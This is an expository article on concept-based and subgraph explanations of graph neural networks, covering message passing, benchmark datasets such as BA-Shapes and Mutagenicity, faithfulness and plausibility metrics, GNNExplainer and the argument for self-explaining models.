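# Concept-based explanations of graph neural networks: what post-hoc and last-layer accounts leave out

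## How a graph neural network computes, and what an explanation of it shows

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of nodes and the edges that join them. For example, a molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. A trained GNN can use this graph to predict a property of the molecule, such as whether it is mutagenic (causes genetic mutations). GNNs are also used for road traffic, power grids, social platforms and the weather, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes them as the default choice for data with relational structure.

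Suppose a network classifies a molecule as mutagenic, and a chemist who has to act on that prediction wants to know why. The network outputs a single probability, which it computes from long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader by themselves. Explanation methods try to turn those numbers into something the chemist can check, such as a group of atoms. What these methods can show depends on how the network computes, which a few lines of arithmetic can describe.

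### One layer of message passing

A graph is written $G=(V,E)$, where $V$ is the set of nodes and $E$ is the set of edges. Each node usually has features, a list of numbers that describe it. For an atom, the features encode the chemical element. Edges can have features too, such as the type of bond. In node classification, the network predicts a label for every node, such as which sport each member of a social network will take up. In graph classification, it predicts one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is mutagenic.

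The networks that matter here compute by message passing: in every layer, each node updates its numbers from those of its neighbours. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit this one scheme. In a single line, the scheme is

$$h_i^{(t+1)}=U_t\Big(h_i^{(t)},\;\sum_{j\in N(i)} M_t\big(h_j^{(t)},h_i^{(t)},e_{ij}\big)\Big).$$

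Here $h_i^{(t)}$ is the network's list of numbers for node $i$ after $t$ layers, starting from the node's features at $t = 0$. $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$, and $e_{ij}$ holds the features of the edge between $i$ and $j$. The function $M_t$ computes one message per neighbour, the sum adds these messages, and $U_t$ combines the total with the node's own numbers. Training fits both functions to data. The sum does not depend on the order of the neighbours. The same functions apply to every node, so, as Bahi points out, one trained network can handle graphs of any size and shape.

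For example, a graph might have three nodes in a row, A–B–C, with the numbers 1, 2 and 4. Each node sends its number as a message to its neighbours, and the update adds the messages a node receives to its own number. A has one neighbour, so its number becomes 1 + 2 = 3. B has two, so its number becomes 2 + 1 + 4 = 7. C's number becomes 4 + 2 = 6. A second layer applies the same rule to the new numbers.

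| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| After layer 2 | 10 | 16 | 13 |

A real layer also uses learned weights. The graph convolutional network (GCN), still a standard baseline in 2026, scales down each neighbour's numbers according to how many neighbours the two nodes have. It then adds up the results, multiplies the total by a learned matrix and replaces negative values with zero.

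Some of the test graphs below have no informative features, so we run the toy example again with a 1 on every node. The first layer then gives 2, 3, 2 and the second gives 5, 7, 5. These values depend only on the shape of the graph, and the two end nodes have the same value because their surroundings look the same. Concept-based explanations use this tendency of similarly placed nodes to have similar values.

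### How far information travels

The inputs at A, B and C are $a$, $b$ and $c$. After one layer, the number at A is $a+b$. After two layers, it is $2a+2b+c$, because the input at C has reached A through B. Each layer carries information across one edge, so after $L$ layers only nodes within $L$ steps of a given node, called its $L$-hop neighbourhood, can have influenced it. *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three layers, where information comes from 3-hop neighbours at most.

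Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) built *GNNExplainer* on this limit. The part of the graph that feeds into a node, which they call its computation graph, and the features inside it fully determine the prediction at that node, so an explanation only needs to consider these. But in a well-connected graph, two or three steps can take in a great many nodes, most of which may have made little difference to the prediction.

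### Embeddings and pooling

A node's embedding at a given layer is the list of numbers the network stores for that node. In the toy example, each embedding is a single number, but real networks use longer lists. For node classification, a final classifier predicts a node's label from its last embedding. Graph classification also requires combining the node embeddings into a single embedding for the graph.

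Global pooling does this all at once, by adding or averaging the node embeddings. The path above gives a sum of 39 or an average of 13. Three nodes with 13 each would give the same result, so the pooled number does not show how much each node contributed. Pooling also lets the prediction depend on the entire graph. Ying and colleagues note that their method's explanation of a graph's label may therefore consist of several disconnected pieces, whereas its explanation for a single node tends to be one connected piece.

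Ying, Morris and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Graph Representation Learning with Differentiable Pooling*, objected that global pooling throws away structure at intermediate scales. Chemists think of a molecule as a set of functional groups, each made of a few atoms, and a single average over atoms has no place for the groups. The alternative is hierarchical pooling, which merges groups of nodes into single nodes and runs further layers on the smaller graph. In their version, DiffPool, a second GNN produces an assignment matrix $S$ with one row per node and one column per cluster. With $Z$ for the node embeddings and $A$ for the adjacency matrix (which records the edges), the smaller graph has

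$$X' = S^{\top}Z, \qquad A' = S^{\top}AS.$$

If the path's nodes A and B go into one cluster and C into another, the merged node has the value 10 + 16 = 26 and the other keeps 13. The edge B–C becomes an edge of weight 1 between the clusters. The edge A–B becomes a self-connection of weight 2 on the merged node, because it is counted once from each end. DiffPool's assignments are soft, so a node can belong mostly to one cluster and partly to another.

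Merging nodes can also carry information further than L hops in the original graph. Networks commonly have two to six message-passing layers, which carry information only a short way across a large graph, but one step between merged nodes may span several steps between the original ones. *Everybody Needs a Little HELP* (Jürß, Magister and colleagues, 2023) lists this longer reach among the advantages of its hierarchical method.

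### The graphs that researchers test on

Three datasets recur throughout this literature. One is BA-Shapes, an artificial dataset that Ying and colleagues introduced along with GNNExplainer. They started with a Barabási–Albert graph of 300 nodes, a random graph in which a few nodes have very many edges. They then attached 80 "houses" of five nodes each (one top, two middle and two bottom) and added 70 random edges. The result is one graph of 700 nodes, and the task is to sort the nodes into four classes: top, middle, bottom, or not in a house. Every node in a house is within two hops of the others. Related datasets use other motifs (small recurring subgraphs), such as six-node cycles or 3-by-3 grids, or attach them to a binary tree. BA-Community joins two copies of BA-Shapes and has eight classes.

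Every node in BA-Shapes starts with the same vector of ones, so the features carry no information. In *Concept Graph Convolutions*, Magister and Liò (2026) report that a GCN classified 96.9% of nodes correctly, while a graph attention network, which takes a weighted average over neighbours, classified only 47.1% correctly. They suspect that the identical starting features caused the attention network's low accuracy, and the arithmetic supports this. An average of ones is one however many neighbours a node has, so the attention network cannot distinguish a rooftop node from a base node.

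The Mutagenicity dataset contains 4,337 molecules, which chemists labelled by their effect on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Researchers hope to see the nitro group (NO₂) and rings of carbon atoms in an explanation, and Ying and colleagues add the amino group (NH₂). These expectations come from chemistry, but they don't always hold. In *Bacterial mutagenicity test data*, a collection from Japanese drug manufacturers, five of the nine nitrobenzenes tested were not mutagenic. Nitrobenzene itself has both a carbon ring and a nitro group, and it is not mutagenic either. Ordinary GNNs in three of the concept papers were 87%, 80.5% and 76% accurate on this dataset, so any account of why such a network predicts "mutagenic" has to cover a fair number of mistakes.

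Reddit-Binary contains 2,000 discussion threads from Reddit. Nodes are users, and an edge connects two users if one replied to the other. The task is to separate question-and-answer threads (from forums such as r/AskReddit) from open discussions (from forums such as r/atheism). In a question-and-answer thread, two or three busy users typically exchange replies with many others, which gives star shapes, while discussions branch more like trees.

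Neither of the real datasets comes with annotations showing which nodes and edges justify each label. Producing them is laborious and takes domain expertise, as *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) observes, and this is mainly why planted motifs are popular. In BA-Shapes the correct edges are already known, so Ying and colleagues could check whether each edge belonged to the planted motif and score each explanation method's edge weights accordingly. Houses and grids are also easy to recognise. Magister and Liò were still using these graphs in 2026, alongside newer artificial ones.

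*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) puts data generation first in its list of evaluation pitfalls. Whoever plants a motif knows what determined the labels, but the network may predict the right label without using the whole motif. For example, in a network with two layers of plain summing, the edge along the floor of a house cannot affect the prediction for the top node, because information crossing that edge needs a third layer to reach it. An explanation that left out the floor would describe this network correctly but score lower when compared with the whole planted house. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) takes the house as the expected explanation for all four classes, including base-graph nodes, even though a base node may have no house close enough to affect its prediction. A high score on planted motifs is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness,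 the degree to which an explanation shows what the model used.

### A subgraph, a class pattern or a set of concepts

The chemist's question can get three quite different sorts of answer. One is a subgraph for a single prediction: these atoms, in this molecule. GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph $G_S$ with features $X_S$ that has as much information as possible in common with the prediction $Y$:

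$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is fixed once the network is trained, so the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the network's prediction least uncertain. Because there are too many subgraphs to try one by one, the method gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights by gradient descent with a penalty on size, and discards the edges with low final weights. *From QSAR to deep learning*, a mutagenicity study, used a cruder test, deleting atoms and recording how far the predicted probability moved. In nine randomly chosen compounds that the model had classified as mutagenic, the atoms that raised the probability lay mainly in aromatic rings (flat carbon rings like that of benzene).

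An explanation can also cover a whole class, showing for example what the molecules that this network classifies as mutagenic have in common. To produce one, GNNExplainer picks a typical member of the class, aligns the explanations of other members with it and keeps the structure they share. Alignment is hard because finding the largest subgraph common to several graphs is computationally intractable in general. Ying and colleagues used only ten explanations per class. For molecules, cutting them into known chemical fragments beforehand can avoid the alignment problem. *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values* does this and averages each fragment's contribution to the prediction over an entire mutagenicity dataset. For a graph convolutional network, aromatic nitro groups, epoxides and aromatic amines were among the fragments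 with the highest averages, consistent with what toxicologists already believed.

A set of concepts sits somewhere between the two. A concept is a group of nodes or subgraphs that the network represents alike and that a person is meant to recognise as one pattern. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) sorts node embeddings into such groups and shows the user a few examples from each. It then explains a single prediction by the group the node falls into or, for a molecule, the groups its atoms fall into. It uses the same groups for every prediction, so the user learns one set of concepts for the whole model. These concepts can be finer than the labels. On BA-Shapes, some of the groups differed in whether the house's link to the base graph was on the near or the far side of the node, a distinction that the four classes do not contain.

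### Afterwards or built in, one layer or several

Concept-based methods differ in part by whether the explanation is produced after training or built into the network. GCExplainer is post-hoc, meaning that it is a separate procedure for analysing a network already trained in the usual way. The Concept Graph Networks of Magister and colleagues are interpretable by design, because they convert node embeddings into concepts and make the final prediction from those concepts.

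Explanations also differ in whether they describe one layer or several. Both of these methods take their concepts from the end of message passing. The method of Jürß and colleagues merges nodes in stages and yields concepts after each stage. Magister and Liò extract concepts at every layer, arguing that concepts found only at the end do not explain the message passing that led to them.

Whether an explanation is built into a network or added after training does not determine which layers it describes. Concept Graph Networks have a built-in explanation that describes only the last layer, and a researcher could apply GCExplainer's grouping to each layer of a trained network.

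## Faithful explanations and explanations people can understand

An explanation of why a network predicted that a molecule is mutagenic might highlight the molecule's nitro group. The explanation is plausible to the degree that it matches the reason people expect, which here might come from what chemists know about mutagenic molecules. It is faithful if it shows everything the network used to make the prediction and nothing else. An explanation can be very plausible but unfaithful, or the reverse.

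Researchers usually measure plausibility by how much an explanation overlaps with an expected answer. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) divides what the two share by everything that appears in either. If the expected answer is a planted house with six edges, an explanation with four of those edges and two others scores 4/8, or 0.5. The calculation doesn't require running the network, so the same highlighted edges get the same score whichever network they are meant to explain.

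Testing an explanation's faithfulness requires experiments on the network. An explanation is sufficient if changing the rest of the graph does not change the prediction, and necessary if changing the explanation does. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, also define strict versions. Strict sufficiency means that no change to the rest of the graph affects the output, and strict necessity means that every change to the explanation does. A strictly faithful explanation meets both conditions. Sufficiency alone is too easy to achieve, since highlighting the entire graph leaves nothing outside to change, so the benchmark *BAGEL* (2022) also measures an explanation's size.

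### Plausible but unfaithful, faithful but unreadable

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, produced plausible but unfaithful explanations on purpose. They used self-explainable GNNs, which select a subgraph and then predict from it. During training, they rewarded each network for correct predictions and also for giving high relevance scores to nodes that the researchers had picked in advance. When they picked the nodes that people would expect, the networks learned to output explanations very close to the human answer. Tests showed that these networks also relied on attributes missing from their explanations. Someone could use this kind of training to hide a network's use of a sensitive attribute. (The same work covers explanations with no relation to the network's reasoning, and a metric called EST for detecting them.)

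A mismatch can also arise without tampering. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* found that a square or a triangle led to the correct prediction about as reliably as the full planted house. *GNNInterpreter* (2022), a method that generates a typical graph for each class, produced patterns that only partly matched some planted motifs. In a follow-up experiment, the network wrongly assigned many graphs with such partial patterns to a class called House-X. An explanation that showed the complete motif would be plausible but would misdescribe this network.

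*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) confirmed an earlier result that a GNN can get a perfect score on AIDS, a dataset of molecules labelled by their activity against HIV, with a simple rule about the number of atoms. An explanation that highlighted a functional group would satisfy a chemist, but it would be wrong about a network that used this rule.

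For the opposite case, they considered a classifier that answers "yes" whenever a graph has at least one edge. In a graph with 500 edges, any single edge is a sufficient explanation, because the answer stays "yes" whatever happens to the other 499. But that edge isn't necessary, because deleting it leaves 499 others. Only an explanation that includes every edge has any necessity, so the whole graph gets the best faithfulness score, even though 500 edges are harder for a reader to understand than the classifier's one-sentence rule.

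Such explanations are also hard to find, because in general the search has to check the network's output on every possible subgraph. Even a graph with 30 edges has more than a billion subsets of edges.

### Turning faithfulness into a score

Since strict faithfulness is all or nothing, practical metrics measure degrees. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues showed that the existing ones fit a single template. Let $R$ be the explanation of a graph $G$, and let $\Delta(G,G')$ be the change in the network's output when an altered graph $G'$ replaces $G$. Then

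$$\mathrm{Suf}(R)=\mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_R}\big[\Delta(G,G')\big],\qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R)=\mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_C}\big[\Delta(G,G')\big].$$

Both are expected changes in output. The distribution $p_R$ covers graphs that keep the explanation and alter the rest, while $p_C$ covers graphs that keep the rest and alter the explanation. A good explanation therefore has a small $\mathrm{Suf}$ and a large $\mathrm{Nec}$. To put both on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better, the authors take

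$$s=e^{-\mathrm{Suf}(R)},\qquad n=1-e^{-\mathrm{Nec}(R)},\qquad \mathrm{Faith}(R)=\frac{2sn}{s+n}.$$

For example, suppose altering the rest of the graph changes the output by 0.1 on average, and altering the explanation changes it by 0.5. Sufficiency is $e^{-0.1}=0.905$ and necessity is $1-e^{-0.5}=0.393$. Their harmonic mean is 0.548, well below the ordinary average of 0.649, because the harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two. An explanation with zero necessity gets zero overall, however sufficient it is.

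These scores are not percentages of a perfect explanation. If $\Delta$ is the change in one class's probability, it can't exceed 1, so necessity can't exceed $1-e^{-1}=0.632$ and the combined score can't exceed 0.775. According to the paper, a value of 0.5 means different things under different metrics.

Most of the metrics in use differ in how they alter the graph:

| Alteration | Applied to the rest of the graph (tests sufficiency) | Applied to the explanation (tests necessity) |
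|---|---|---|
| Erase all of it | Fid− | Fid+ |
| Delete random edges | RFid− | RFid+ |
| Multiply by the relevance scores | PS | PN |

Erasing everything outside an explanation can leave a graph unlike any in the training data. For example, a nitro group by itself is not a molecule, so the network's output on it may reflect how unusual the input is. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* warns that this problem can make many existing measures ineffective. Alternatives include deleting a few random edges, which is a milder change, or replacing the rest of the graph with the corresponding part of another real graph.

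### Why the scores disagree

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues proved that an explanation with perfect sufficiency under one choice of alterations can get the worst possible score under another. The proof requires only one altered graph that contains the explanation and gets a very different output, because the second metric can put all its probability on that graph. They argue that a faithfulness score means little without its settings, since a bank that certifies its own explanations could pick a lenient metric and not disclose which one it used.

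They also compared three networks that select subgraphs, LECI, GSAT and CIGA, on an artificial dataset called Motif2. Each graph in Motif2 joins a base, such as a tree or a wheel, to one of three motifs, and the motif determines the label. The networks' sufficiency scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were as follows.

| Base graphs | Alterations to the rest of the graph | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
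| Seen in training | Swaps and deletions | 81 | 78 | 65 |
| Seen in training | Deletions only | 82 | 84 | 73 |
| New | Swaps and deletions | 83 | 76 | 85 |
| New | Deletions only | 88 | 79 | 86 |

On familiar bases, LECI ranks first if the test includes swaps, and GSAT ranks first if it only deletes edges. On new bases, CIGA moves from last place to first or second. Some of these reversals are weak evidence, because the scores varied between the five training runs by as much as the gaps between networks. For instance, LECI's score of 82 has a standard deviation of 3, and GSAT's 84 has a standard deviation of 2. CIGA's rise from 65 to 85 is larger, though its standard deviations are 7 and 9. On a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, the order was the same in all four conditions. The experiments therefore found less disagreement than the extreme amount the proof allows.

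Sufficiency and plausibility also differed widely in the same networks. On Motif2, the explanations from GSAT and CIGA had an overlap of only about 0.25 with the planted motifs.

Some necessity scores are flawed because adding irrelevant edges to an explanation does not lower them. Suppose a one-layer graph neural network classifies the node at the end of a long row. Only the edge to its immediate neighbour can affect the prediction, so a good explanation contains just that edge, while a bad one contains the whole row. Fid+ gives both explanations the same score because it deletes the entire explanation, which leaves the end node on its own in either case.

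RFid+ deletes each edge in the explanation independently with the same probability. If that probability is 0.3, the one relevant edge has a 30% chance of deletion whether the explanation contains two edges or two hundred. The proposed alternative deletes a fixed number of edges. If it deletes one edge, the chance of removing the relevant edge is 1/2 in an explanation of two edges and 1/10 in an explanation of ten, so adding irrelevant edges lowers the score.

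The fixed number is based on the average graph size in the dataset, because scaling it with the explanation would bring back the original fault, and scaling it with the input graph would make the score depend on things outside the explanation. For example, if an explanation highlights two edges, deleting 10% of the graph removes one of them when the graph has 10 edges and both when it has 20.

They then tested both scores on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, keeping either the top 30% or the top 90% of edges. RFid+ gave 18 for the small explanations and 21 for the large ones, so it slightly favoured explanations that cover nearly the whole graph. The new score gave 54 for the small explanations and 34 for the large ones.

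### When the only faithful explanation is the whole neighbourhood

Even with a sound metric, perfect faithfulness may not be worth having. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues proved that for some networks, a strictly faithful explanation contains no information about what the network learned.

The theorem applies to ordinary GNNs that are injective, meaning that different inputs never give the same output, so every layer must preserve all distinctions between inputs. The task has two classes, and the allowed changes can remove or alter parts of the graph but not add new ones. For node classification, nodes may receive messages only from their neighbours. The metric must also count changes in probability, so a move from 0.91 to 0.90 matters even though the predicted label stays the same. For a network with $L$ layers, the argument about a single node runs as follows.

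1. Changes outside the $L$-hop neighbourhood cannot reach the prediction, so the neighbourhood is strictly sufficient.
2. Because the network is injective, any change inside the neighbourhood changes the probabilities. With two classes, one probability falls when the other rises, so the metric registers the change whichever class it tracks.
3. If an explanation leaves out an edge in the neighbourhood, deleting that edge changes the output. The explanation is not strictly sufficient.
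4. If an explanation includes an edge outside the neighbourhood, deleting that edge changes nothing. The explanation is not strictly necessary.

The only strictly faithful explanation of a node's label is the node's whole neighbourhood. For a label on the whole graph, it is the entire graph, because pooling lets every node influence the output.

Anyone can work out the $L$-hop neighbourhood from the graph and the number of layers, without the learned weights. If one injective network predicts whether molecules are mutagenic and another predicts whether they dissolve in water, both get the same explanation for every molecule. The paper describes this as a trade-off, because injectivity also lets a GNN distinguish as many graphs as message passing permits.

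The theorem does not cover modular networks, in which a detector selects a subgraph and a classifier predicts from it. A small subgraph can be strictly faithful in these networks, but the conditions are demanding. The detector has to select the same subgraph after every allowed change to the rest of the graph. The classifier has to be injective and use nothing outside the subgraph. To exclude outside information, it needs the original node features, because the detector's embeddings already contain information from the surrounding nodes. It also needs relevance scores of exactly zero for everything outside the subgraph, and a final pooling step over the selected nodes only. Such an explanation depends on what the detector learned, so readers can learn something about the network from it.

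The paper presents this as a conceptual blueprint, and none of the six popular architectures it examines met all the conditions. Adding the missing parts had mixed effects. Exact zeros raised the faithfulness of a network called RAGE from 33 to 46 on a dataset of molecules that may cross the blood-brain barrier. On Motif2, the same change cut GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53% and its faithfulness from 61 to 24, probably because exact zeros are hard to train with gradient descent. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) had already identified limitations in both self-explainable networks and the metrics used to test them.

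### Whether real networks meet the conditions

Injectivity is a strong assumption, and the summing network on the path A–B–C does not satisfy it. After two layers, the number at A is $2a+2b+c$, which is 10 for the inputs 1, 2 and 4 and also for 2, 1 and 4.

Dropping the assumption doesn't make smaller explanations faithful, though. Changing any one input to that network alone still changes the result, so an explanation of A's value that left out C would fail strict sufficiency just as before. An explanation with all three nodes fails strict necessity, because some changes to it cancel out. This network therefore has no strictly faithful explanation, which is a worse result than the theorem's.

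An explanation can be smaller when the network ignores part of its input. The attention network on BA-Shapes is an extreme example. All nodes have identical features, so averaging them always gives the same result, and deleting edges between a node and its neighbours does not change the node's embedding as long as the average includes the node itself. The node alone is then a strictly sufficient explanation under edge deletions. This explanation is also useful because it shows that the network ignores the graph's structure.

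In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for such blind spots in trained networks. They kept a graph's edges fixed, started from random node features and adjusted them until the network's first-layer activations nearly matched those for the original graph. They tested six architectures, including GIN, which its designers built to be injective. On Cora, a graph of scientific articles, the new features had a cosine similarity of only about 10% with the originals, yet GIN gave 97% of the nodes the same label as before. On PubMed, another dataset, the figures were 19% and 99.8%.

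A near match in activations does not disprove injectivity, because a tiny difference may remain. But under strict faithfulness, that difference would matter as much as one that reverses the prediction. Exact collisions also occur, because a layer that replaces negative values with zero erases every difference among them. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues acknowledge doubts about whether training can produce an injective GNN.

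Changing edges gave a different result. Xu and colleagues searched for different graph structures that would produce matching activations in two architectures, GCN and ChebNet. The search ended with structures almost identical to the originals, and even then only about 80% of the predicted labels agreed. They concluded that no such alternative structures exist for these models. A failed search can't prove that, but it suggests that trained networks are much more sensitive to edges than to node features. Many explanation methods select edges, so the theorem is closer to practice than the results on features suggest.

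### Relaxing the demand

Few users need strict faithfulness. If a metric counts only changes in the predicted label, the proof no longer holds, because many small changes do not affect the label. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues accept that an explanation can be faithful enough while being much smaller than the neighbourhood. They recommend strict tests for high-stakes uses or where someone might tamper with the input, and looser tests where only minor changes are likely.

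It is not obvious how much to relax the definition, or in which direction. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied a definition based only on labels that allows additions, so an explanation is sufficient if every graph that contains it gets the same label. In MUTAG, a small dataset of mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, they found a mutagenic molecule that is a subgraph of a non-mutagenic one. No part of the smaller molecule, not even the whole of it, is a sufficient explanation for the label "mutagenic", because the larger molecule also contains it.

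Nine of ten datasets of molecules, proteins and text contain at least one such conflict. The conflicts come from the correct labels, so they affect every classifier that fits those labels and every method that explains by selecting part of the input. In MUTAG, 25 of 183 molecules are contained in a molecule with the other label. For one MUTAG molecule, no subgraph can guarantee more than a 73% chance that another molecule containing it has the same label.

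The larger Mutagenicity dataset looks much better. It has 13 such molecules out of 4,333, and changing 0.35% of its labels would remove every conflict. These counts cover only pairs in which both molecules are in the dataset, so they are lower bounds for chemistry as a whole.

Allowing only deletions avoids this problem, but the whole graph then always counts as sufficient, and for some classes nearly any subgraph does. If a network classifies a graph as having no cycles, deleting edges can never create one. Weinbauer and colleagues point out that a single node is then a sufficient explanation, though it reveals nothing about how the classifier works. That node would score poorly on necessity, which is a good reason to report both halves of the score.

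### Explanations that are not subgraphs

All of these results concern explanations that select part of one input, and some of the problems come from that format. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues built a dataset in which every node is red or blue and the label is the more common colour. In a graph with 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, any 41 blue nodes are a sufficient explanation under deletions, because they outnumber the red nodes whatever else is deleted. They are also necessary in the sense that deleting all 41 reverses the label. But there are about $2\times10^{15}$ ways to choose them, and a drawing of one choice would wrongly suggest that those nodes were special. The sentence "there are more blue nodes than red" explains the label without singling out any nodes.

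To make such rules available, the authors combined a subgraph-selecting network with a simple linear model of the summed node features. On the red-and-blue task, the combined network relied on the linear model. Removing the linear model cut accuracy from 100% to 50%, while removing the subgraph-selecting network made no difference. The authors could read the expected rule from the linear model's weights. On a task where the label depended on a motif, the combined network used the subgraph-selecting network instead, and a subgraph is a sensible format for explaining a motif.

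The theorem also does not cover concepts. Two networks with the same number of layers have the same $L$-hop neighbourhoods but can have different concepts, because concepts come from learned embeddings. Weinbauer and colleagues likewise say that their notion of sufficiency does not apply to explanations that use prototypes (typical examples) or similar instances, and GCExplainer presents concepts in a similar way.

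An explanation can be unfaithful even if the theorem doesn't apply to it. People may immediately recognise a concept as "the top of a house" while the network goes on to use differences between the nodes grouped under it. A direct test would be to replace one node's embedding with that of another node in the group and check whether the prediction changes. The usual score for concepts is completeness, the accuracy of a simple classifier given only the concepts. High accuracy shows that the concepts carry enough information to predict the label, but not that the network used them.

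### Asking people

Testing whether people can understand an explanation requires experiments with people, and for GNNs these are few and small. In *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), the researchers themselves served as the experts. They scored explanations from their own method and from GNNExplainer on ten tasks, without knowing which method had produced each explanation. *GraphXAIN* (2024) recruited 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners, who judged six explanations on qualities such as satisfaction and convincingness. However, a convincing explanation can be unfaithful, and machine-learning experts may read a graph differently from the chemists who would have to use the explanation.

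*Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested sentences describing a change to the graph that would alter the prediction. Participants rated sentences about changed node features as clearer than sentences about changed edges. This is awkward for graph explanations because edges distinguish a graph from a table of features.

In the largest of these studies, reported in *GnnXemplar* (2025), 60 participants each compared five written explanations with subgraph drawings of the same content. They preferred the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons. The reported significance test somewhat overstates the certainty of this result because it treats all 300 answers as independent, although each person gave five. A preference for text also doesn't show that its readers could better predict what the network would do with a new graph. The preference was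 not statistically significant on one of the five questions, for which the researchers had deliberately chosen a small, simple subgraph. People may therefore object to crowded drawings more than to drawings in general.

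## Explaining a network afterwards, or building one that explains itself

A chemist who wants reasons for a network's predictions can explain the network after training or replace it with one that explains itself. GNNExplainer is the usual example of the post-hoc approach. Many later methods build on it, and it is still in use, for example in *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025).

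### How GNNExplainer finds a subgraph

GNNExplainer explains one prediction at a time. In practice, Ying and colleagues replace its mutual-information objective with the simpler one of finding a small part of the graph on which the network still gives a high probability to the label it predicted for the full graph.

The method learns a weight for every edge by solving

$$\min_M\; -\log P\big(\hat y \mid A\odot\sigma(M),\,X\big).$$

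Here $\hat y$ is the predicted label, $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $X$ holds the node features. $M$ contains one adjustable number per edge, and $\sigma$ turns each number into a weight between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each edge by its weight. Besides the penalty on size, another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

For example, suppose the path A–B–C has inputs 1, 2 and 4, with weight $m$ on A–B and $n$ on B–C. After two layers of summing, the number at A is $v = (1+m^2)+4m+4mn$. This equals 10 with both edges ($m=n=1$), 6 without B–C ($n=0$), and 1 without A–B ($m=0$). If a classifier labels A "high" with probability $\sigma(v-5)$, that probability is 99.3% on the full path and 73.1% without B–C.

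With a size penalty of 0.5 per unit of weight and no other penalty, the best compromise gives A–B a weight of 1 and B–C a weight of about 0.24. At these weights, the network gives "high" a probability of 87.5%. The method would then discard B–C for its low weight and present A–B as the explanation, although the probability is only 73.1% with A–B alone.

GNNExplainer also learns a feature mask that applies to all nodes in the subgraph. It hides a feature by replacing it with values sampled from the data rather than setting it to zero, because zero can itself be informative. If the prediction stays the same, the feature was probably unimportant.

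The output for one prediction is a small subgraph and a short list of features. For a molecule in the Mutagenicity dataset, Ying and colleagues show a carbon ring with NH₂ and NO₂ groups and list the atom types carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen as the important features. On planted motifs, the method's explanations were on average 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives', and up to 43.0% more accurate on the grids. But the researchers limited the explanation's size to the true size of the motif, which nobody would know for a real molecule. For the real datasets, they chose a limit of ten.

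### Why the subgraph can be unfaithful

GNNExplainer's objective captures sufficiency, as *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes, but not necessity, the other half of faithfulness. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, a subgraph with one of them scores well, even though deleting it wouldn't change the prediction.

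Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, found problems with the sufficiency half too. They required a subgraph to respond to small changes in the same way as the full graph, and measured the error as

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\big(F(G_S)-F(G_S-\epsilon)\big)-\big(F(G)-F(G-\epsilon)\big)\Big]^2.$$

$F$ is the network's score for the predicted class, $G_S$ is the subgraph and $\epsilon$ is a random change to the edges. In the toy example, reducing edge B–C from 1 to 0.8 lowers the number at A from 10 to 9.2. The explanation A–B doesn't contain that edge, so its number stays at 6. The squared difference between the two changes is $0.8^2=0.64$.

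One problem is that GNNExplainer tries to maximise the probability of the network's prediction, whatever that probability was on the original graph. If the network originally gave its prediction a probability of 60%, a subgraph that raises it to 95% scores better than one that keeps it at 60%. The objective also does not reward matching the network's behaviour on graphs close to the original.

Wang and colleagues compared the usual GNNExplainer with a version that keeps every edge at its learned weight. On Cora, the graph of scientific articles, random changes to edge weights gave an average error of 3.81 for the usual version and 0.09 for the one that keeps every edge. They concluded that the low-weight edges are not noise. On BA-Shapes the errors were 0.26 and 0.28, so testing only on graphs with planted houses would not have revealed the problem.

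Their own method, KEC, did far better on Cora, with an error of about 0.0004. But KEC fits its parameters to minimise this error, so the comparison favours it. In a separate check that doesn't depend on the metric, they ran explanation methods on copies of a network saved at different stages of training. GNNExplainer without discarding, and PGExplainer, a faster method with the same objective, seemed to find the relevant edges even when the network performed badly, so their explanations can't have been describing that network very closely.

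### The case for interpretability by design

These could be the faults of particular methods. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that the post-hoc approach itself is at fault, and that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand directly. Research on self-explainable GNNs makes a similar case for uses such as drug discovery and power grids. The case has three premises:

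1. An account that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.
2. Ordinary training does not reward a model for being understandable.
3. High-stakes decisions require the model's actual reasons.

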